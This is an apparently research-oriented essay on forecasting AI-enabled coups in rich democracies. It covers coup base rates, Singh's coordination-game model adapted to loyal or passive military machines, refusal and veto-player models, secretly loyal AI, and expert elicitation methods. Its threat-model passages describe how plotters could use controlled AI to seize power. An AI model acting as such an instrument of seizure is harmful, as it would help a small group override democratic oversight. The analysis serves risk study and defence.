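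No reasonable cut-off for a democracy's age or income excludes the United States in 2021. Whether its record includes a coup attempt depends on how one classifies 6 January. To classify an event as a coup attempt, the Cline Center requires an initiator, a target with real power over national policy, a credible threat to that power, illegal or irregular means, and organisation. Two days after the storming of the Capitol, it considered the evidence on two of these criteria ambiguous. By 27 January, court documents and first-hand accounts had persuaded it that all five were met.

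According to KVIA, its only other American entry at the time was a 1948 conspiracy by Communist Party members. In Asia Times, Chin and Wright also count Trump's pressure on local officials and Vice-President Mike Pence as a self-coup attempt. The count for the United States is still zero under Powell and Thyne's definition.

South Korea, the other recent case, came closer to losing its democracy than its six hours of martial law suggest. GIGA reports that planning had begun by March 2024 and that President Yoon had appointed former pupils of his high school to key security posts. Special forces and military intelligence units took over the election commission's buildings. They arrived late at the National Assembly, where civilians blocked their way to the main hall while legislators gathered to vote. Some soldiers refused orders or stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units complied.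 GIGA concludes that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

The courts treated it as a serious crime. In July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon in the first of several cases, and he had also appealed against a life sentence for rebellion (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

South Korea should have been fairly safe by the usual measures. It had elected its governments freely for 37 years. Kaufman (2025), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, puts its income at $37,675, just above Argentina's in 1976, adjusted for inflation. Kaufman finds that South Korea and the United States are the only countries above Argentina's 1976 level whose democracies have recently deteriorated.

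The table applies the formulas to different versions of the record. The 1,800 country-years in the last row are a guess at what a lower cut-off might add.

| Reference class and definition | Attempts | Country-years | Upper limit | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year cut-off, 6 January not counted | 0 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| The same, with clusters of five | 0 | 300 (effective) | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.17% |
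| 50-year cut-off, 6 January counted | 1 | 1,500 | 0.32% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 30-year cut-off, 6 January and South Korea counted | 2 | 1,800 | 0.35% | 0.17% | 0.14% |

Raising the number of attempts from zero to two roughly quadruples Jeffreys's estimate but less than doubles the upper limit. The assumption about clusters affects the limit much more, and it has the least evidence of any assumption.

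Both attempts failed, so this group has still had no successful seizures of power. But two failures are weak evidence that rich democracies are good at defeating attempts. Even if half of all attempts succeeded, two in a row would fail a quarter of the time.

The definition of a breakdown matters even more than the definition of a coup. Treisman ran his model on several indices and got an annual risk for the United States of 0.04% with Polity and 0.07% with V-Dem. The risk was 0.6% with Freedom House, where a breakdown means losing the "free" rating, and 0.00002% with LIED, which is based mainly on whether elections are competitive. The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest. Over ten years, the Freedom House figure comes to about 6% and the LIED figure to 1 in 500,000.

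The Polity index stopped classifying the United States as a democracy in 2020, which Treisman considers inconsistent with the index's own rules. It did so again in early 2025, according to *Is American democracy doomed?* by the political scientist Brian Klaas in The Garden of Forking Paths. Przeworski points out that disagreements over classification are becoming harder to avoid because gradual takeovers have no exact date, whereas German democracy ended on 23 March 1933 and Chilean democracy on 11 September 1973.

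### What the quiet years are worth

Rich, old democracies have had no coups in 1,500 country-years, which gives sceptics of AI-enabled coups a strong argument. If the risk had been 1% a year, we would expect about 15 coups. The chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 3.5 million, or 5% if coups came in clusters of five. So anyone who puts the current risk at 1% a year or more needs to explain what has changed.

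Alarming signs often don't mean that a breakdown is likely. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, argues that people notice a sign that preceded a past catastrophe, such as timid conservatives in Weimar Germany, and forget how often the same sign appeared and no catastrophe followed. Suppose the risk of breakdown is 0.1% a year, and a warning sign appears before 80% of breakdowns but also in 10% of other years. A country with that sign would have a risk of only about 0.8%. Treisman offers these biases as hypotheses and has no direct evidence that they explain the current alarm about democracy.

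Skeptonomics suggests that a president who won't commit to accepting an election result could plausibly raise the risk to 5% or 10%. For the risk to rise that much from 0.5%, such behaviour would have to be 10 to 22 times as common before breakdowns as in other years. That's possible, but nobody has measured it, and old democracies have had hardly any breakdowns from which to measure it.

Przeworski was less sure of his numbers after the 2020 election. In the 2021 article he suggests that the usual predictors may work only up to some tipping point, or that they leave out a factor that did not matter before. His example is polarisation, which might become dangerous only once a country is rich enough for cultural conflicts to displace economic ones. In February 2025 he wrote in his diary that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening in Washington.

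The need for many people to cooperate would be an omitted factor of this kind, since every country in the record had soldiers and officials who could refuse, as the conscripts in Algeria did. If AI made such people unnecessary, the formulas would still give 0.2%, but that would be a limit on the risk of coups that need their cooperation. Treisman likewise accepts that his own forecasts hold only if the mechanisms behind past breakdowns persist.

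A forecaster who believed such a break had occurred in all 25 countries would have to restart the count. After one year without a coup, the record would contain 25 country-years, and the upper limit would be about 11% a year. The limit would fall to 1.2% after ten such years and return to 0.2% after 60. The early limits would be high because there would be so little data, and they wouldn't be evidence of high risk.

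Ignoring the old years entirely is probably too pessimistic, since politicians in rich democracies would still have relatively weak motives to seize power. A forecaster could instead count each old year as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one tenth, the 1,500 years become 150 and the upper limit is 2%, while a fraction of one half gives a limit of 0.4%. The right fraction depends on how many people a seizure of power would still need and how likely they would be to refuse, and a record without coups contains no information about either.

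## Modelling how many people a seizure of power needs

Some political scientists study these two quantities directly, by asking why soldiers join or refuse to join a coup. A forecaster can build a small model from their theories, reduce the number of human helpers to represent machines taking over the work, and see how the outcome changes.

### Why soldiers join a coup

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, won by the side with more firepower, or an election among officers, won by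 the more popular side.

Much of Singh's evidence comes from seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They were thinking of themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side that was more likely to win. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

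Singh also examined the Soviet coup of 1991, which failed even though the top commanders supported it. Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters then called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would not obey.

Coups led by senior generals succeeded most often in Singh's data, and the success rate fell with the rank of the leader. Later data on who led each coup show the same pattern. Senior officers are better placed to make others expect a coup to succeed, partly because they can call the top commanders to a meeting, which a lieutenant can't do. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call such a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander leaves with good reason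 to think that the others support the coup.

Orbach accepts Singh's theory in general but thinks Singh relied too heavily on Ghana and was wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some of their undecided superiors seemed ready to join them. The rebels lost that chance when the emperor, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. Singh's theory can explain this, since every officer could also tell from the order which side would win. The Strategy Bridge describes a case that is harder for the theory to explain. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the broadcasts and confused senior officers into inaction, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

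The evidence is also limited because Singh counted only coup attempts that involved part of the state's military, police or security forces (quoted in Anderson, 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). The plotters in all 471 cases therefore relied on people who could change sides.

### A coordination game with machines

Singh's theory can be reduced to one inequality. Plotters need a share k of the armed forces to join them, and everyone who doesn't join resists. A soldier gains b from having joined the winning side, and joining costs c in danger whichever side wins. A soldier with no idea how many colleagues will join might treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that at least k of them join is then 1 − k, so the soldier joins if

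b(1 − k) ≥ c

The assumption about beliefs has some support from game theory. In models called global games, everyone has slightly different private information about the government's strength. Game theorists have shown that a soldier who is exactly undecided in such a model should hold the assumed beliefs.

If k is 0.5 and c is 60% of b, soldiers want a 60% chance of winning and see only a 50% chance, so nobody joins. Now let machines that obey the plotter make up a share a of the force. The plotter still needs k in total, but only k − a has to come from people, who make up 1 − a of the force. The share needed among people is therefore

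(k − a) / (1 − a)

When a is 10%, the plotter needs 44% of the people, each soldier sees a 56% chance of success, and nobody joins. When a reaches one sixth, the plotter needs 40% of the people, the chance rises to 60%, and everyone joins. The machines supply a third of the force the plotter needs, and the rest comes from people who would otherwise have stayed out but now expect to win. So evidence that armies will need human crews for decades, such as Steckler's, does not settle the question.

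The tipping point comes when a equals

1 − b(1 − k)/c

The fraction b(1 − k)/c measures how close a country already is to a coup that soldiers would join. A country with no coups probably has a value below 1, but its history gives little evidence of how far below. At 0.95, soldiers would join once 5% of the force is automated and loyal to the plotter, and at 0.6 they would join once 40% is. Neither country would have had a coup before automation. If soldiers would lose more by joining than they would gain by winning, none join at any level of automation, and the plotter needs machines for the whole of k.

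A regression could easily miss this. Suppose the tipping point is one sixth in every rich democracy, and a modeller has data from rich democracies with automated shares of 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%. None of them has had a coup, so when the modeller adds the automated share as a predictor, it appears to have no effect. The model would then predict almost the same risk for a country at 20%, which is past the tipping point, as for a country at 0%. More data from countries below the tipping point would make the modeller more confident in this mistaken prediction.

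In practice, soldiers differ in what they stand to gain and countries have different tipping points, so the risk across many countries would rise more gradually than in this example. Passing the tipping point means only that a coup would have enough support if somebody attempted one.

### Helpers who might refuse

A simpler model leaves out expectations and calculates the chance that nobody refuses. If each of n helpers refuses with probability r, independently of the others, that chance is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1%, it is about 0.004% for 1,000 helpers and about 90% for 10. On these figures, AI that cut the number of helpers from 1,000 to 10 would make it about 20,000 times as likely that nobody refuses.

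The effect is that large only if soldiers decide independently whether to refuse, which they rarely do. They hear the same orders and watch one another. Suppose the average refusal rate is still 1%, but the 1,000 soldiers serve in 20 units and each unit follows its commander. Only 20 people then decide, and the chance that none of them refuses is 82%. Replacing 10 of the commanders would raise it only to 90%. In the extreme case, everybody refuses in 1% of plots and nobody refuses in the rest, so the chance of no refusals is 99% however many soldiers there are.

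Plotters also choose whom to approach. Someone who needs ten helpers can ask close friends, but recruiting 1,000 means asking people they hardly know. The refusal rate itself will therefore tend to be lower when a plot needs fewer helpers.

The model also assumes that a single refusal stops the plot. That is reasonable while a coup is being planned, when one person can warn the government, but less so once it is under way, because a battalion can usually do without a few soldiers. If a plot with 1,000 helpers could tolerate 50 independent refusals, a 1% refusal rate would almost never stop it and a 10% rate almost always would. The refusal model is therefore better suited to the secret stage of a plot, while the coordination game is better suited to the hours after the plot becomes public.

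AI could lower refusal rates without replacing anyone. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI is making officials easier to observe by combining records that used to sit in separate systems, which helps politicians find and punish the disloyal ones. If monitoring halved the refusal rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that none of 1,000 independent helpers refused would rise from 0.004% to about 0.7%.

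### People whose refusal counts for more

Both models treat helpers as interchangeable, although a chief justice or the commander of the capital's garrison can block more than a clerk can. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo a veto player. He used the idea to explain why some governments struggle to pass new laws. Change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. But an extra veto player makes no difference if it would accept every change the others accept.

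A forecaster might list the legislature, the highest court, the election authority and the army as institutions that could block an executive takeover. If each had an independent 20% chance of going along, the chance that all four would do so is 0.16%. But if the president's party already controlled the legislature and the court, and both were certain to go along, the chance would be 4%. Counting institutions without checking who controls them would then understate the probability by a factor of 25.

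With automation, the court would keep its legal right to rule against the president, but machines could replace the people who enforce the ruling. The forecaster therefore needs to ask who would carry out each veto and whether a machine could do that person's job.

*Coups* (2025) uses selectorate theory, which classifies states by the size of the coalition whose support a leader needs to stay in power. It argues that coups are likely when this coalition is small or intermediate. Leaders of rich democracies need very large coalitions. If the paper's argument is right, replacing some of the people these leaders depend on with machines could shrink the coalition towards the sizes at which coups are likely.

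An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In an invented example, a ruler with an army of strength s has a yearly risk of 4% divided by s of falling to rebels or invaders, and 1% times s of falling to the army. The total risk is lowest at a strength of 2, where it is 4%. If loyal machines made an army of any given strength only a quarter as dangerous to the ruler, the best strength would rise to 4 and the total risk would fall to 2%.

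The dilemma may be less severe than this. McMahon and Slantchev argued in 2015 that generals who overthrow a government also inherit its enemies, so a serious outside threat can make them more loyal.

Many rulers create a separate guard to protect themselves from the rest of the army. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guard units probably made capture less likely. A guard of machines could protect an elected president from rebellious colonels, but it could also protect a president who had decided to ignore the courts.

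### Who controls the machines

Dictators have often chosen loyal subordinates over talented ones because talented generals are the most dangerous, which leaves the state badly run. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains why he and Bruce Schneier, his co-author on a Foreign Affairs article, doubt that AI will free rulers from having to choose between loyalty and talent.

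Gunitsky and Schneier accept that AI can help rulers watch their subordinates or replace them. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. But engineers still have to build, maintain and retrain such systems, and a ruler usually can't judge the engineers' work. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up auctioning the empire. During an armed march on the capital like Yevgeny Prigozhin's, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the system's alerts by a few hours. The Russian government already treats such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022, it gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

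Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A foreign plotter who relied on those models would have needed the US government's consent.

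Closer monitoring can provoke resistance from officials and cast suspicion on innocent people. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials being monitored. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that any such system must trade false alarms against missed threats. For example, suppose software screens 10,000 officers, ten of whom are plotting. If it catches nine of the plotters and wrongly flags 5% of the other officers, the ruler gets a list of about 509 people, about 500 of whom are innocent. A higher threshold for flagging might produce only 50 false alarms but miss half of the plotters.

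Purging all 509 could make a coup more likely. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that indiscriminate terror topples regimes, while selective terror protects them. The ruler also needs somebody to carry out the purge. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can still shirk or disobey.

Gunitsky and Schneier argue convincingly that automation would shift a ruler's dependence to other people without ending it. Their argument is less reassuring about coups, because if 30 engineers could control what thousands of officers once controlled, a plotter would need only those 30, and the engineers might be the plotters. In the refusal model, the chance that 30 independent helpers all go along is 74% if each has a 1% chance of refusing, but only 4% if each has a 10% chance. Nobody knows which refusal rate is closer for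 engineers, who may find it easier than soldiers to get another job.

Time matters too, because a dictator needs the engineers to stay loyal for years, while a plotter may need the machines to obey for only a few days. The argument also assumes that AI will keep needing human engineers. Gunitsky expects this for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced the systems will soon be fully autonomous. In Forethought's secret-loyalty scenario, the head of an AI company has already replaced the engineers who might have objected.

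### Machines that stand aside and machines that resist

In the game so far, everyone who doesn't join the plotters resists them. Davidson's suggestion that a loyal tenth of a country's military AI might be enough is different, because the other nine tenths do nothing in a crisis. The game can include this case if the plotters need half of the forces that take part rather than half of all forces, so that passive machines don't count. In the table, c is still 60% of b, and each machine counts as one soldier.

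| Loyal machines | Passive machines | Machines that resist | People | Share of people needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 44% | Nobody joins |
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 50% | 40% | Everyone joins |
| 15% | 15% | 0% | 70% | 39% | Everyone joins |
| 15% | 0% | 15% | 70% | 50% | Nobody joins |

If a tenth of the force is loyal to the plotters, the coup fails when people make up the rest, but succeeds when passive machines have replaced enough of those people. When no machines resist, the coup succeeds once there is one loyal machine for every five people. A government could therefore make a coup easier by buying machines that no plotter controls, if those machines replaced soldiers who would have resisted.

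Machines can also strengthen the defence. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. In the last two rows of the table, a plotter controls one supplier's machines, and a second supplier provides an equal number. The plotter still has enough support for a coup if the second supplier's machines merely stop operating, but if they defend the lawful government, they cancel out the plotter's machines.

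Machines built to resist a coup might fire on soldiers who were obeying lawful orders, since it is often unclear during a coup who is lawfully in command. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) includes unclear chains of command and compromised human authority among the situations for which designers have to decide how AI should behave. A machine that stops whenever it is unsure is safer in most emergencies, but in a coup its passivity helps the plotters.

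Defenders can also change what soldiers expect. During a coup, digital tools like those that helped the protesters Feldstein and Joshi describe might let officers confirm within minutes that most of their colleagues were still loyal. The officers would then stop treating every level of support for the coup as equally likely, and the coup could fail even after passing the tipping point. But plotters could use AI to fake such confirmation, so the advantage may go to whichever side soldiers already trust.

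### What the coup record can test

The share of a force that is automated should be fairly easy to count, but the share that would obey a plotter is much harder to know if loyalties are secret. Past coups are only a rough guide to k, because those that succeeded with a few battalions don't show what share would be enough against an army that resisted. The ratio of c to b is even harder to estimate. Punishments for failed plotters and surveys of officers give some indication, but officers' answers in peacetime may not predict what they would do during a coup.

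*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* fits the Cline Center's data to a coordination game in which a coup succeeds if the share of people who join at least equals the regime's strength. The data rarely record how many people joined, so the study treats popular attempts as strong and conspiratorial ones as weak. Of the 82 strong attempts, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 weak ones did. According to the study, these labels do not measure participation. The lack of successes among weak attempts may mean very little, because the Cline Center uses "conspiracy" for plots that were thwarted before anyone acted.

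The fitted model also leaves much of the decline in coups unexplained. It includes a yearly trend that lowers the benefit of a coup for reasons other than income, growth, democracy or the regime's age. That trend alone would reduce a country's annual risk of an attempt from 10% to about 2.4% over 50 years. The study does not set aside later years to test the model's forecasts. It also cites laboratory experiments that found only limited support for the behaviour that global games predict.

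A more basic problem with applying the model to AI is that it assumes the benefits of a coup determine whether people attempt one, and the regime's strength affects only whether they succeed. Lowering the regime's strength in the study's simulation increases successful coups by about 15% but doesn't change the number of attempts. If AI made governments easier to overthrow, the model would therefore predict more successful coups but no more attempts.

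Capozza's theory predicts nearly the opposite. Plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so they attempt more coups when coups become easier, and the success rate stays near one half. That would explain why the rate has changed so little over the long run even as coups became rarer. If Capozza is right, a forecaster who watched only the success rate would not notice that AI was helping plotters. Counting attempts as well as successes would help show which theory is right, but only after enough attempts had occurred.

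Capozza also argues that numbers alone give plotters no weight. In this theory, their weight comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so a mob can't be treated as a small coup. The Institute for Advanced Study notes that Thailand's army took power in May 2014 without using any tanks. A forecaster can allow for differences in weight by applying the game only to the units that could decide a coup, such as the capital's garrison.

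### From a tipping point to a probability

Since nobody knows the ratio of c to b, a forecaster can use a range. Suppose the forecaster keeps k at 0.5, assumes that everyone who doesn't join resists, and treats every value of c from 55% to 90% of b as equally likely. The chance that a country has passed its tipping point is then about 2% when plotters control machines that make up 10% of the relevant force, 21% at 20%, 47% at 30% and 81% at 40%.

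These are the chances that a coup would have enough support. To estimate the risk of a successful coup, a forecaster also needs the chance that a plotter gains control of the machines and the chance that the plotter then acts. Suppose machines make up 30% of the relevant force throughout a decade, though the real share depends on how fast militaries adopt them. The chance of enough support is then 0.47. If there is a 5% chance that a plotter gains control of all the machines during that decade, and a 10% chance that this plotter then attempts a coup, the risk is 0.47 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.24% over the decade. This estimate assumes that a coup succeeds whenever it has enough support, and it leaves out ordinary coups.

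The answer is sensitive to the range assumed for c. If c could be as high as 150% of b, the 47% would fall to 17% and the final figure to about 0.09%. A forecaster can't learn from the coup record which range is right for a rich democracy, and so has to rely on the judgement of people who know its armed forces and the AI they use.

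## Asking experts for probabilities

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine probability estimates from people with relevant knowledge. Engineers use it to study failures in nuclear power stations, where data are scarce and waiting for more failures would be dangerous. For AI-enabled seizures of power, a panel could estimate quantities that no dataset contains, such as the chance that a plotter gains control of a country's military machines, or that the plotter is then willing to use them.

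### Choosing the panel and the questions

No profession covers the whole subject. A coup scholar may know how plotters won over colonels in Ghana but not whether an army could tell that a drone had been secretly programmed to obey someone else. An AI researcher may be able to judge that but know little about coups. Specialists in civil-military relations know who can give orders to whom, and which orders officers would probably refuse. A panel of twenty might have five people from each of these three fields and five forecasters with good records on other political questions.

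A survey's results can depend more on who agrees to take part than on who is invited. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. Others joined through professional networks or an open self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

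Suppose 40% of the relevant experts put a risk at 10% and the other 60% put it at 0.5%. Their median estimate is 0.5%. If the worried experts are three times as likely to accept an invitation, they will make up two thirds of the panel, and its median will be 10%. Selection could also bias the estimate downward, for instance if a defence ministry recruited only its own officers. Organisers can roughly gauge the bias by asking everyone who declines for a single probability estimate.

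The panel then needs a precise question, with its list of countries, its closing date and its definition of control. It also helps to break the question into steps, each of which assumes the one before:

- Will machines make up at least 30% of the armed units near the capital by 2036?
- If so, will one small group be able to command most of those machines without anyone else's consent?
- If so, will that group attempt to seize power?
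- If it does, will it keep control for 90 days?

Conditions like these show where people disagree. Steckler and Cotra would probably give very different answers to the first question, but they might agree on the last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used conditional questions for this purpose in a small pilot on how much AI could speed up AI development (METR, 2025). It surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

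Conditional questions also make it possible to check whether each panellist's answers are consistent. Suppose a panellist gives a 30% chance that machines will make up most of the capital's garrison, a 4% chance of a seizure if they do and a 0.2% chance if they don't. The overall probability has to be 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 1.34%. If the panellist also gives an overall probability of 5%, at least one of the answers is wrong, since the overall figure can't be higher than both conditional ones.

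### Private estimates, discussion and revision

When a group meets and talks, people tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank, which is a particular problem on a panel with serving officers. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. Panellists send in their estimates and reasons, see a summary of everybody's answers, and revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, the experts saw one another's comments, without names, and charts of the panel's ratings.

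The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Each panellist first privately gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to choose too narrow a range around it. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names and leads a discussion of the differences. The panellists don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator pools these.

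If one panellist's best guess is 8% and everyone else's is below 1%, the discussion might reveal that this panellist had counted a president who slowly packs the courts and uses AI only to write speeches. Once the facilitator explains that AI must replace at least 1,000 people for a case to count, the panellist may lower the estimate to 1%. But the others should raise their estimates if the panellist was instead thinking of a weakness in military software that they had not heard of.

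Discussion does less to resolve deeper disagreements. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave superforecasters and specialists months to persuade one another about threats to humanity. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

Organisers can also show the panel what a statistical model predicts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, including Beger and Ward, tested this in a competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2023). Skilled forecasters who saw a model's predictions did better than those who saw only historical data. The team warns that such models are poorly suited to rare events and to cases where the context has changed in ways the data don't reflect, and an AI-enabled coup would be both. Even so, panellists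 should probably see the estimates for old democracies without coups, roughly 0.03% to 0.2% a year, so that anyone who gives 3% has to explain the difference.

### Testing the experts

Some panellists will be better judges than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model weights them by their performance on test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For this subject, a test might ask how many soldiers joined the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, or how many people it takes to operate a particular drone.

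For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

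where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | Calibration score |
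|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true answers were outside B's ranges, so B is badly overconfident.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of a wide background range that interval i covers, and the organisers average it over all the questions. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If A scores 1 for information and B scores 3, their weights are 0.83 and about 0.005, so A has more than 99% of their combined weight.

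With only ten questions, this system can give almost all the weight to one or two people, and the organisers lose the range of knowledge they recruited the panel for. An officer could also know the crew size of every drone and still be a poor judge of whether a president would attempt a coup. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) cites a review that ranked the best signs of an accurate forecaster. Accuracy on earlier forecasts came first, and measures of expertise such as knowledge tests came last. So if the organisers can wait a few months, forecasts of real political events would probably make better test questions than facts about drones.

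### Combining the answers

Suppose three panellists give 0.1%, 2% and 20% for the same event. The organisers could take the average, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To get the last, they turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 0.001, 0.0204 and 0.25. They multiply the three, take the cube root to get 0.0172, and turn that back into a probability of 1.7%. The first row of the table shows all three results, and the other rows change one panellist's answer.

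| Estimates | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 20% | 7.4% | 2% | 1.7% |
| 0.1%, 2%, 40% | 14% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1.8 million, 2%, 20% | 7.3% | 2% | 0.14% |

The panel's most worried member largely determines the average. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the most confident sceptic. In the last row, one panellist is as sure as Przeworski was in 2020, which cuts the geometric mean by a factor of twelve. A single answer of zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even if one of them is right.

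The best rule for combining the panellists' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they saw the same evidence and made different errors, the geometric mean of their odds is a reasonable way to cancel the errors out. But if each believes a different account of the world, and each account has a one in three chance of being correct, the laws of probability lead directly to the average of their probabilities. Disagreements about AI-enabled coups seem closer to the second case, because much depends on whether machines will replace soldiers soon, late or never. That favours the average, as long as the organisers publish the individual estimates next to it.

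Forecasting tournaments often go further and make the pooled estimate more extreme. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious, so the group should be more confident than its average member. Martin tested such a rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament team. He gave more weight to forecasters who had been accurate and who updated often, averaged their probabilities, and then replaced the average p with

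pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is 1.5. This turned out to be the most accurate of the methods he compared, with an AUC-ROC of 0.985.

The formula raises 80% only modestly, to 89%, but it cuts 7.4% to 2.2% and 2% to 0.3%. The AUC does not show whether those lower numbers are right, because it does not measure calibration. An organiser who copied this rule from the tournaments would reduce a 2% estimate of coup risk to about a seventh of its value, with no evidence that panels exaggerate the probability of such events in the way the rule assumes.

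### How well political experts have done

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they had given little or no chance happened anyway, so a very low probability from a distinguished expert offers little reassurance that the event won't happen.

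Tetlock later got much better results by choosing and training forecasters. He and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which entered a tournament that the US government started in 2010. Its forecasters trained in probability and worked in teams. Martin reports that they were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

The political scientist Jay Ulfelder ran an online survey in which people saw two countries at a time and chose which was more likely to have a coup attempt. These choices are much easier to make than numerical estimates, and enough of them will rank every country in the world. But even a correct ranking would not show whether Canada's risk was 0.2% or 0.0002%.

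The best recent evidence on threats to a rich democracy comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey of 568 political scientists in July. In past surveys, such experts had given bad events higher probabilities than the outcomes justified. Bright Line Watch therefore compared the old forecasts with what had happened and used the pattern to correct the new ones. For example, if events with a median forecast of 30% had occurred 15% of the time, a new forecast of 30% would become 15%.

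Since December 2025, Bright Line Watch has also run a tournament on Metaculus about possible damage to American democracy in 2025–2026. By August 2026, 11 of its 37 events had occurred, four of them before the tournament opened. The other seven included the five that forecasters had rated most likely. The remaining two had forecasts of 13% and 7%, and were surprises mainly because of the detailed rules for what counted. For example, one event was a senior military leader on active duty joining an election campaign, and it counted as having occurred because a vice-admiral ran for Congress less than six months after leaving active service. A question about AI-enabled coups would have far more rules of this kind.

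Bright Line Watch separates attempts from successes, as a coup forecast should. If the president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, the experts gave a 60% chance that it would take effect. They gave a 79% chance that prosecutors would file charges if the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent, but only a 7% chance of a conviction by 2030. The group suspects that these conditional estimates are also too pessimistic but has no past data to correct them with.

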